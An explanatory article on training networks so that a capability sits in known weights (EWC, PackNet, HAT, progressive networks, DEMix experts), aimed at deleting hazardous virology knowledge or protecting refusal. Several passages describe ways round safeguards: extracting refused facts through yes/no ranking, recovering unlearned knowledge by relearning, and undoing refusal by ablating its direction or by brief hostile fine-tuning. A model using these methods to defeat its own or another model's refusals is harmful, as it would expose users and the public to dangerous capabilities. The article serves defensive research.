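# Training a neural network so that a behavior is stored in chosen parameters

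## What it means to choose where a network stores a behavior

Localization means training a neural network so that a behavior or body of knowledge depends on a known part of it. Developers of language models could use it to delete a dangerous skill without retraining the model from scratch, or to keep a safety behavior, such as refusing to help with a weapon, intact while the rest of the model keeps learning. Ordinary training makes both hard because it lets any parameter contribute to any skill.

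Virology is a common example. Knowledge of viruses is used to make vaccines but could also be used to engineer a pathogen, so Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* treats it as a subject to switch on for vetted users and off for everyone else. Suppose a developer wants a model that knows medicine but not virology. The virology texts are the forget data, whose effect the developer wants to be able to remove. The medical textbooks, and any other data whose effect the model should keep, are the retain data.

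### One step of training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. The model reads text as a series of tokens (words and pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and it is low when the model gave the true next token a high probability.

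A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the network reads a batch of text and makes its predictions. A second calculation, the backward pass, then works from the loss back through the network and finds, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that one parameter moved a little. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient. It tells the optimizer, the rule that makes the actual changes, in which direction and how far to move each parameter to reduce the error. In the simplest case the rule is

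$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, g_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is one parameter, $g_i$ is its entry in the gradient, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because $g_i$ points toward higher loss. Training repeats this step over the whole body of text. The formula has no term for location, so a page on viruses can move the same weights as a page on heart disease.

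### The parts of a Transformer

The language models in the following sections are mostly Transformers, a design that stacks many similar layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a Transformer as a set of components that all read from and write to one shared channel, the residual stream, which does no processing of its own. For each token, the stream holds a long list of numbers. The list starts as a code for the token, and every layer adds its output to those numbers.

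Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head might carry the word "influenza" from early in a sentence to the place where the model has to name a drug. The other main component, the MLP layer, works on each token separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron reads the stream, computes a single number (its activation), and adds that number times one fixed vector back into the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Deleting a neuron therefore removes one term from the sum and leaves the other terms as they were, but later layers learned to work with the full sum and may do worse without it.

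The network's layers share a residual stream that has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that the neurons in the first half of a 50-layer model outnumber those dimensions a hundred to one.

### Why skills end up in shared weights

The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so training does not inherently favor a tidy arrangement of weights over a tangled one that predicts equally well. The tangled one often needs less capacity. For example, medicine and virology both draw on cells, immune responses and drug names, and a network that learned these twice would waste capacity. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) give a small demonstration in *Gradient Routing* with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. They trained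 it on half of the ten handwritten digits and found that its compressed codes were also sufficient to rebuild the other half, which it had never seen. They call such capabilities entangled.

Unrelated skills can share weights too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron outputs, with the directions nearly at right angles. An active feature then also registers weakly as several others. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once, which makes rare features the natural candidates for sharing neurons this way, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Specialist hazardous knowledge is presumably rare in general text, so it may be among the harder things to find in one place in the network.

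Researchers disagree about how far real models work this way. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons have an understandable function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. But a neuron with one clear output can still respond to unrelated subjects. One neuron they studied, in an open 8-billion-parameter model, contributes the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of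 neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as model size increased, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

Who is right may not matter much to someone who wants to remove a subject from a model. Readable neurons would help them find where the model stores virology, but Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Some skills are stored in fewer places. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention heads specialize on their own during training, and that switching off a small set of them damages a chosen capability. The study's purpose was to find capabilities, though, and damaging one is a weaker result than reliably removing it. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried four methods that search a trained model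 for the weights or features to edit, and none clearly beat edits that ignored location. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) argues that no subset of weights can isolate a capability, since the same weights also carry general features. That argument is about adapting models that ordinary training has already produced, and it leaves open whether a different kind of training could produce a model in which such a subset exists.

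### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

A model may fail to answer a question about viruses because it lacks the knowledge, or because something stops it from outputting knowledge it has stored. Refusal training and classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs both work in the second way. Anthropic says that neither changes what the underlying model has stored.

Proud and Fram showed the difference with harmless material. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse certain geography questions, and both refused all 159 held-out questions, such as one asking for the capital of Canada. The researchers then had a much weaker model propose candidate answers and asked the refusing models whether each was correct, yes or no. When the true answer was on the list, the refusing models favored it 90.8 percent of the time, against 96.2 percent for the original model.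 An attacker would have gained nothing, since the weaker model's most frequent answer did about as well over the full set. But the refusing models still contained the facts, because the ranking came from their own yes-or-no odds.

Post-hoc unlearning goes beyond refusal and changes a finished model's weights to suppress something it has learned. The developer would take a model that knows virology and train it further until it answers virology questions poorly. The model may still hold the knowledge, however. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: suppressed behavior, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting, which it defines as being equivalent to a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. It finds no method that reliably achieves true forgetting. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*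 (2026) similarly describes how a model can pass standard tests of forgetting even though the supposedly forgotten information can still be recovered.

The surest way to keep a capability out of a model is data filtering, which here means removing the virology texts before training starts. Most work on capability removal uses a filtered model as its standard of comparison. But filtering can also remove harmless data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98 percent of hazardous biology texts, but only 44 percent of what it flags is hazardous, and using it means discarding over 8 percent of the training data. A filtered model also has one fixed set of capabilities, so a developer who wants a second version for a vetted virology lab has to train a second model.

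Researchers use a relearning test to distinguish suppression from absence. They fine-tune the model (train it a little more) on some of the forget data and measure how fast the capability returns. Recovery alone doesn't show that the knowledge was still there, because a model never trained on virology could also learn it from enough text. Researchers therefore compare the model with a filtered one, and a much faster return suggests that the knowledge was there all along. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme case. After an edit meant to suppress a memorized secret, a single training step on the secret restored it, whereas the unedited model took two steps.

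### Which weights learn and which weights act

Methods for localization control which weights may change, which weights act, or both. Control over change is easiest to see as an extra factor in the training step:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i\, g_i$$

If every $m_i$ is 1, this is ordinary training. Holding $m_i$ at 0 for some weights throughout a stage of training freezes them. In gradient routing, $m_i$ depends on the text. For a virology paper, it might be 1 for a reserved block of weights and 0 for all others, so that only that block learns from the paper. A penalty instead adds a term to the loss that grows as chosen weights move away from their old values, which limits their movement without freezing them.

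Control over action works in the forward pass. An activation mask multiplies the outputs of chosen neurons by zero, so that they add nothing to the residual stream. In mixture-of-experts models, layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a learned router picks a few to run for each token. This router is unrelated to gradient routing. Ablation makes the choice permanent. After training, the developer sets the virology block to zero and releases the rest of the model.

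Switching off part of a network during a prediction also stops that part from learning from it, but a part whose weights are frozen can still affect the prediction. Cloud and colleagues leave the forward pass unchanged, so general medical knowledge helps to predict a virology paper even where only the reserved block learns from it. Leaving the block active also lets it learn from related texts that nobody labeled. Shilov and colleagues also control which parts are active. They switch the reserved block off on retain data, which trains the rest of the network to predict that data without it.

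| Tool | What it controls | When the developer chooses the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Which weights may change during a stage of training | Before that stage |
| Penalty on movement | How far weights drift from their old values | After earlier learning, before new learning |
| Gradient routing | Which weights learn from which data | Usually before training |
| Expert modules | Which sub-networks act, and so which ones learn | Before training, or when adding an expert |
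| Adapter (such as LoRA) | A small set of added weights learns while the original model stays frozen | Usually after the main training |
| Localized post-hoc edit | Which existing weights to alter or delete | After training |

To choose where a behavior is stored before training, someone has to decide which subjects will matter and label at least some of the data. Choosing after training doesn't require predicting which subjects will matter, and it is the only option for a model that already exists, but someone then has to find the right weights. Cloud and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of this search explains why models pruned to remove a concept can relearn it so quickly.

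### Removing a capability and protecting a behavior

When the goal is removal, success depends on the weights that remain. If a developer deletes a block that stores virology, the remaining weights must hold no second copy of that knowledge, and the network must still work on medicine. Whether the block could withstand further training hardly matters, since the developer is going to delete it.

A protected behavior has to keep working while other weights change around it. Suppose the developer has traced the refusal of pathogen-design requests to a known set of neurons and frozen their weights. Later training could still disrupt the refusal. The neurons read from the residual stream, so if training changes what earlier layers write there, the same weights will produce a different output. Later layers could also learn to cancel the neurons' output. This is plausible, since Elhage and colleagues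 saw hints that some components already clear information from the stream by writing its negative. A backup copy of the behavior elsewhere in the network would defeat an attempt to remove it, but is useful when the goal is to protect it.

Knowing where a behavior is stored could still make it easier to check. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring a localized module and treating strong activity as a sign that the model is using the capability stored there. But cleanly deleting a block that stores virology knowledge is no evidence that frozen refusal weights would withstand an attack, and making refusal robust doesn't remove the virology knowledge. Protection against one attack also may not work against another. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing after an attacker deletes the internal direction associated with refusal. Under that attack, these models refused 89 to nearly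 100 percent of the time, while three models with plain refusal training stopped refusing altogether. Eight steps of hostile fine-tuning brought refusal down to 20 percent or less in all six models.

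## Elastic weight consolidation and fixed masks protect earlier learning

The older reason for controlling which weights change is to prevent catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains on task A and then on task B often abruptly loses the ability to do A, because training on B changes weights that A depended on. Mixing the old data with the new prevents this, but the developer must then keep all the old data and retrain on it for every new task.

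*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After the network learns task A, EWC estimates how much each weight matters to A. While the network learns task B, a penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly the more it matters to A. The idea came partly from experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen and stay that way through later learning, and the mouse loses the skill if researchers selectively erase those changes.

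### Deriving the penalty

One can treat training as a search for the weights that are most probable given the data. Bayes' rule starts from a prior, which is the probability of each setting of the weights before the data come in, and combines it with the probability that those weights give to the data. The result is the posterior. If the data come in two parts, the posterior after task A can serve as the prior for task B:

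$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. The second term contains everything that matters about task A, so the developer can throw away that task's data.

Nobody can calculate that second term exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian (a bell curve) centered on $\theta_A$, the weights at the end of task A. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, spells out the reasoning. Training has brought the loss on A to a minimum, where its slope is zero, so for small movements the loss rises as a quadratic. How steeply it rises depends on the curvature, which for a whole network is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal of this matrix, one number $F_i$ for each weight,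 and ignores how weights interact. The network then minimizes

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \left[ F_1\,(\theta_1 - \theta_{A,1})^2 + F_2\,(\theta_2 - \theta_{A,2})^2 + \cdots \right]$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on task B and the bracket has one term for every weight.

The derivation has the number of examples in task A in place of $\lambda$. In practice, researchers choose $\lambda$ to set how much the old task counts.

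$F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to its weights:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_A}(y \mid x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2 \right]_{\theta = \theta_A}$$

To estimate the Fisher information $F$ for weight $i$ in an image classifier, we take an image from task A and calculate how much a small change in the weight would alter the log probability of each possible label. We square these numbers and average them in proportion to the probability the network gives each label, then average the results over many images. Near a minimum, $F$ matches the curvature of the loss, and estimating it requires only the kind of gradient that ordinary training already computes.

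A single weight is enough to see the effect. Suppose its value after task A was 0, the loss on task B is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, and $\lambda = 1$. EWC then minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}F\theta^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta = 1/(1+F)$. If $F = 9$, the weight moves only to 0.1. The loss on B falls only from 0.5 to 0.405, and the estimated loss on A rises by 0.045. Moving the weight to 1 would have raised the estimated loss on A by 4.5. If $F = 0.1$, the weight moves to about 0.91 and the loss on B falls to about 0.004.

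Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect a real network, which has many weights, to learn B mostly by changing those with low $F$. But $\lambda$ multiplies every $F$, so a large value also restricts the unimportant weights. With $\lambda = 90$, the weight with $F = 0.1$ would stop at 0.1 too.

### Digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. For each task, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random way, so that the task was as hard as the original but needed a different solution. With ordinary training, a network began to get worse at the first task as soon as it started on the second. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the first task better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned three tasks in turn and did well on all of them. Earlier methods had given reasonable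 results on at most two.

The researchers also compared the $F$ values of different tasks to see whether the tasks depended on the same weights. When the patterns differed only in an 8-by-8 square in the middle of the image, two tasks used similar weights throughout the network. When the patterns differed over a 26-by-26 square, nearly the whole image, EWC gave the tasks more separate weights in the early layers, where they needed different processing, but the tasks still shared the layers near the output.

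The harder test used ten Atari games, drawn at random from 19 that a network could play at human level when trained on each one alone. A single network played the ten in turn, sometimes returning to earlier ones. Each game was scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned to play several games, but its total was lower than that of ten separate networks.

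The researchers supplemented EWC in this experiment with three other mechanisms: a store of recent play for each game, a few weights reserved for each game, and a separate module that recognized which game was being played. They set $\lambda$ to 400, estimated $F$ from 100 small batches of stored play, and applied the penalty for a game only after 20 million frames of that game.

### Faults in the penalty

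To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network that had learned one game. Noise that spared the weights with high $F$ did less damage than noise spread evenly, so $F$ does at least partly measure importance. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to $F$, did just as much damage as noise that spared the high-$F$ weights, which means EWC underestimated how much some weights mattered.

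*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) attributes such underestimates to vanishing gradients. When a network already gives the right label a probability near 1, the gradient on that example is almost zero, so even a weight the network relies on can get a low $F$.

EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, so it can overestimate or underestimate the damage from changing several weights together. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, yet EWC penalizes it. Raising both by the same amount does twice the damage that EWC estimates.

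Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a penalty after each task, centered on the weights at the end of that task, and kept the earlier penalties. Huszár showed that from the third task onward this counts the first task twice, since the weights at the end of task B already reflect the penalty for task A. In the one-weight example with $F = 1$ for both tasks, training on B ends at 0.5, halfway between the best values for A and B. When task C begins, the penalties centered on 0 and 0.5 together pull the weight toward 0.25, which favors A. Huszár's correction keeps a single penalty, centered on the latest weights, and adds up the $F$ values, so the storage it needs doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

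$\lambda$ has no standard value. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) sets it to 0.5 when using EWC as a baseline for language models, while the Atari work used 400. The values differ partly because researchers compute $F$ in different ways and rarely say how, as van de Ven (2025) points out in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. A common shortcut is to add up the gradients of a batch before squaring them, which makes gradients with opposite signs cancel.

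Van de Ven compared five methods on small photographs from ten classes, which the network learned two at a time. Average accuracy was 84.9 percent with the exact calculation, 83.4 percent with the batch shortcut and 69.5 percent without EWC. With only 500 old examples per estimate, the exact calculation still gave 84.6 percent and took much less time. On handwritten digits all five methods reached about 99 percent, but the batch shortcut needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation, so copying $\lambda$ from another paper is risky.

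Even a well-tuned penalty is a compromise. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) tested several methods designed to prevent forgetting and found that they did significantly worse than a network trained on all the data together.

### Reserving weights for each task

EWC always allows some drift. Other methods prevent it by giving each task weights that later tasks cannot change. In *PackNet* (2017), Mallya and Lazebnik started from VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs. PackNet sets the smallest half of the weights in each layer to zero, briefly retrains the others to recover lost accuracy, and then freezes them. It then trains the zeroed weights on a new task, such as telling bird species apart. The network still uses the frozen weights during this training, so the bird task can build on what the network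 learned from ImageNet. PackNet then zeroes three quarters of the bird weights, retrains and freezes the rest, and trains the zeroed weights on the next task.

PackNet also stores a mask that records which task first used each weight. When the network runs an old task, the mask switches off the weights added for later tasks, so the old task uses exactly the same network as before. Freezing the old weights alone would not guarantee this. However, someone has to specify which task to run, and the network can't do all its tasks at once.

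The first round of pruning raised the error on ImageNet from 28.4 to 29.3 percent, and it stayed there as Mallya and Lazebnik trained the network to classify birds, cars and flowers. Errors on those tasks were 25.7, 18.1 and 10.1 percent, compared with 22.6, 14.0 and 8.7 percent for separate networks. The combined network took up 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate ones.

Each task left fewer free weights for the next. Of about 134 million weights, roughly 67 million were free after ImageNet, 50 million after one more task and 37 million after two. The error on the cars task was 16.0 percent when it was the first task after ImageNet and 19.9 percent when it was the third. Mallya and Lazebnik recommend adding the most difficult or unrelated task first.

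PackNet chooses weights by size, with a fixed percentage for each task. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, let training choose the mask instead. Their method, HAT, gives every unit (a neuron or an image filter) a number between 0 and 1 for each task and multiplies the unit's output by it. Training adjusts these numbers along with the weights and pushes them close to 0 or 1. An extra term in the loss discourages a task from using units that no earlier task has claimed. For the next task, HAT changes the gradient of the weight that connects unit $j$ to unit $i$ to

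$$g'_{ij} = \left[\,1 - \min(a_i, a_j)\,\right] g_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the highest value that any earlier task gave to unit $i$. If earlier tasks used both units, the factor is close to 0 and the weight hardly moves. If they left either unit unused, the weight can learn freely, because the old tasks' masks keep that connection from affecting them.

Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets in random order, using networks with about 7.1 million weights for each method. Their forgetting ratio is 0 if a network performs as well on the tasks it has learned so far as a network trained on those tasks together, and −1 if it does no better than chance.

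| Method | Ratio after two tasks | Ratio after eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.20 | −0.66 |
| Freezing all layers except the last | −0.20 | −0.44 |
| EWC | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Progressive networks | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| HAT | −0.02 | −0.06 |

HAT continues to perform better partly because it can assign more units to a hard task than to an easy one. The masks also make it easy to monitor how much of the network is in use and which weights a later task reuses from an earlier one.

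Progressive networks, the other strong method in this comparison, cannot forget at all, so their score reflects how well they learned each task with a fixed share of the weights. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, designed them to grow. Each new task gets its own network, called a column, and the older columns stay frozen. When there are two columns, layer $i$ of the new one computes

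$$h_i^{\text{new}} = f\!\left( W_i\, h_{i-1}^{\text{new}} + U_i\, h_{i-1}^{\text{old}} \right)$$

where $h_i$ is the output of layer $i$ and $f$ is a fixed function. The weights $W$ read from the column's own previous layer, and the weights $U$ read from the previous layer of the old column. A later column has a separate set of $U$ weights for each older column. Nothing flows the other way, so a new column cannot disturb an old one.

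On new Atari games, networks with two columns scored on average 132 percent of what a fresh network scored during training, and networks with four columns scored 141 percent. Fine-tuning gave 133 percent but overwrote what the network had learned from the earlier game. In the basic design, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of columns, and Rusu and colleagues found that each added column used less of its new capacity than the one before. The user also has to know which column to run.

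A network of fixed size eventually runs out of free weights. *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that methods with hard masks perform well until then and degrade drastically afterward. AdaHAT instead allows small, controlled changes to weights reserved for earlier tasks. This removes the guarantee that the network's behavior on old tasks stays the same, but AdaHAT did better than HAT on long sequences of tasks.

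### Results in large language models

The evidence for EWC in language models is mixed. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, trained an open model with 2 billion weights on Lithuanian web text. They estimated $F$ using MMLU, a benchmark of questions in 57 subjects, as a substitute for the original training data (task A). The model's scores dropped significantly without the penalty, but with it the model kept its English abilities on all seven benchmarks and improved in Lithuanian on five. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from $10^2$ to $10^{12}$. At the top of that range the model seemed to have changed very little, and they call the best value an open question.

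EWC did worse on a longer series of tasks in *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to LoRA adapters on models with 8 and 9 billion weights. When the penalty was weak enough for the models to learn new tasks, they lost an average of about 10 percent of their score on each task by the end of the series. A penalty strong enough to nearly eliminate this loss left the models far worse at new tasks than they would have been without the penalty. EWC also needed 6.5 gigabytes of storage per task. These findings don't contradict the Lithuanian ones, since Šliogeris and colleagues trained all the weights and added only one task.

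Ning and colleagues think part of the problem is that each weight serves many unrelated concepts. When they protected the weights important to one task, this restricted the features other tasks use 0.91 to 0.96 times as much as the protected task's own features, so the protection was barely selective. The ratio fell to between 0.43 and 0.61 when they instead protected features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once.

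Their alternative to EWC penalizes changes in those features. One version needs no old data and only 197 kilobytes of storage per task. It scored higher than EWC on average, though in one of three settings the gap was within the variation between runs. It is unclear how much this supports the idea that concepts overlap in individual neurons, which other researchers dispute. Either way, the poor selectivity matters to a developer who hopes to use $F$ to find a capability.

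*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that penalties such as EWC fail to retain old knowledge. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the idea of masks by restricting updates to selected weights, with no separate adapter for each task.

Some of the best results against forgetting come from a method that leaves every weight free to change. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a model generate text before it learned something new. During the new training, they penalized changes in its predictions on that text. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting when a model with 1 billion weights learned Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware.

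However, the method is limited by the model's spare capacity. A very small model that had trained on 17,000 tokens per weight had little left and could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. In another experiment, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more, so training only a few weights does not by itself protect earlier abilities.

Replaying the model's own text may well be a better choice than EWC if the only goal is to prevent forgetting. But replay doesn't show where the model stores a skill, so it doesn't help someone who later wants to delete one.

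### What a developer could delete afterward

In EWC, high values of $F$ mark the weights that matter to the old task, and the penalty steers new learning toward the others. A developer might use this to preserve safety training while a model learns something else. But a weight with a high $F$ for virology could also matter to medicine. Even very different digit tasks shared their later layers, and Ning and colleagues found that protecting weights restricted other tasks nearly as much as the protected one. Deleting the weights with the highest $F$ for virology would probably damage much other knowledge as well.

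PackNet and progressive networks fix which weights a task can change before training on that task begins. Suppose a model is trained on virology last, and its earlier training data contained none. Deleting the virology weights would restore the earlier model exactly, and, as with data filtering, none of the remaining weights would have been trained on virology text.

Removing an earlier task is harder because later tasks build on it. PackNet's bird classifier, for example, would fail without the ImageNet weights. A developer would also have to label the hazardous data and train on it separately, after everything they want the network to keep. Ordinary training text for language models mixes subjects, and Marek and colleagues note that the boundaries between a language model's tasks are often unclear. To use reserved weights on such text, a developer would need a way to update different weights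 for different documents during the same stage of training.

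## DEMix and FlexOlmo give each body of data its own expert

Mixture-of-experts models update different weights for different pieces of text within a single stage of training. Developers adopted the design mainly to save computation, since such a model can have many weights but use only a fraction of them on each token. If each expert also held one subject, a developer could remove a model's knowledge of virology by deleting the virology expert. Ordinary training rarely separates subjects this cleanly, so DEMix and FlexOlmo assign each expert to a body of data in advance.

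### The standard mixture-of-experts layer

The experts usually take the place of the Transformer's MLP layer, while all tokens still share the same attention heads. Mixtral, an open model that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mixtral of Experts*, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a small matrix of learned weights, which gives a score $s_i$ for each expert. It keeps the two highest scores, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of those two experts' outputs:

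$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top 2}} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top 2}} e^{s_j}}$$

If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other six experts do not run, so they learn nothing from that token. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token.

The router learns along with the experts, and without correction it tends to send most tokens to a few of them. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing term to the loss, such as

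$$L_{\text{balance}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, P_i$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With eight experts and one expert per token, the term equals 1 when the work is evenly spread and 8 when a single expert does everything. It favors an even split of the tokens, whatever they are about.

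### What learned routers sort by

Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in Mixtral that specialized by subject and found no obvious ones. The router used the experts in very similar proportions for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and only a set of synthetic math problems differed slightly. Some of the routing followed syntax. For example, the router kept sending the indentation in code to the same experts.

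Mixtral may be an extreme case. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, note that developers of several other models saw different subjects activate markedly different experts. They suspect Mixtral differs because its developers built it from an already trained model. But they show that a router sends tokens with similar internal vectors to similar experts, and this similarity often doesn't match any subject a person would name.

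Subject specialization is easier to see in individual neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored the neurons of six models by how much each added to its layer's output on a given kind of text, such as medicine or code. Among the top 6.25 percent of neurons, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 percent, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent.

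However, the neurons for one subject were spread over experts that also served other subjects. Between 13 and 23 percent of all experts held an unusually large share of a subject's neurons, and together they contained 66 to 83 percent of the neurons that ranked highly for that subject alone. Deleting these experts would leave up to a third of those neurons in place and would damage other subjects too.

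Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached a similar conclusion by studying the router. For each expert in one layer of the open model gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped the features by meaning. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups, compared with the one group expected for an expert devoted to a single subject and the roughly 16.6 expected for random features.

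They suggest that load balancing is partly responsible. A small batch of training text covers few subjects, so the router can use all the experts only by spreading each subject over many of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts in the deeper layers as performing narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in mathematical typesetting.

### DEMix replaces the router with a label

In *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), the source of a document determines its expert. The training data came from eight sources, which the researchers call domains: newswire sentences, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. Every MLP layer became a set of eight experts, one per domain. For a document from domain $d$, the weight of expert $j$ during training is

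$$g_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every token of a medical paper therefore goes through the medical expert in every layer, and the other seven experts learn nothing from it. The attention heads and the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) are shared and learn from all the data. The model needs no load balancing because each expert gets the same amount of data.

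The smallest model had 512 million parameters and used 125 million on each token. The largest had 7 billion and used 1.3 billion. Gururangan and colleagues compared the perplexity of these models with that of ordinary models that did the same amount of computation per token. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

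At the smallest size, DEMix reached an average perplexity of 18.4, against 19.9 for an ordinary model trained with the same balance of data. At the largest size, DEMix was slightly worse, at 13.8 against 13.6. The domains where DEMix did worse at that size were web pages, news articles and Reddit. These cover many subjects and overlap with other domains, so they benefit more from shared weights.

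### Text without a label

A user's question arrives with no domain label. DEMix then estimates how well each expert fits the text so far and mixes the experts accordingly. By Bayes' rule, the weight of expert $j$ is

$$g_j = \frac{\pi_j\; p(\text{text so far} \mid j)}{\sum_k \pi_k\; p(\text{text so far} \mid k)}$$

where $p(\text{text so far} \mid j)$ is the probability the model gives the text when it uses expert $j$, and $\pi_j$ is the prior weight of that expert. Suppose only the medical and news experts are plausible, they have equal priors, and the text is four times as probable under the medical expert. Their weights are then 0.8 and 0.2.

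Gururangan and colleagues tried this on eight new sources, including tweets, contracts and research papers on Covid-19. At the smallest model size, the best single expert for each source gave an average perplexity of 28.8, worse than an ordinary model's 25.9. Mixing the experts, with priors estimated from a sample of the new text, lowered it to 21.4. Mixing also lowered the largest model's perplexity on the original eight domains, from 13.8 to 13.4. Even when the source of a text is known, the mixture often gives weight to more than one expert. For Reddit comments, the weights were roughly 80 percent for the Reddit expert, 11 percent for web pages and 8 percent for news.

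A developer can also add a domain later by copying the closest existing expert and training only the copy. The other weights stay frozen, as in progressive networks, so the new training cannot overwrite what the model learned earlier. Adding one expert for each of the eight new sources lowered the small model's perplexity on them from 21.4 to 16.0.

### Removing a DEMix expert

To test removal, Gururangan and colleagues switched off one expert at a time in the smallest model and measured perplexity on that expert's domain. They compared the result with that of a model trained from scratch with old books in place of that domain.

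| Test text | All experts | Its expert removed | Never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight domains | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing an expert had nearly the same effect as never training on its domain. For medical papers, however, removal raised perplexity only about two thirds as much as leaving the papers out of training. The shared attention heads and embeddings had also learned from those papers, and Gururangan and colleagues say that removing an expert therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten its domain.

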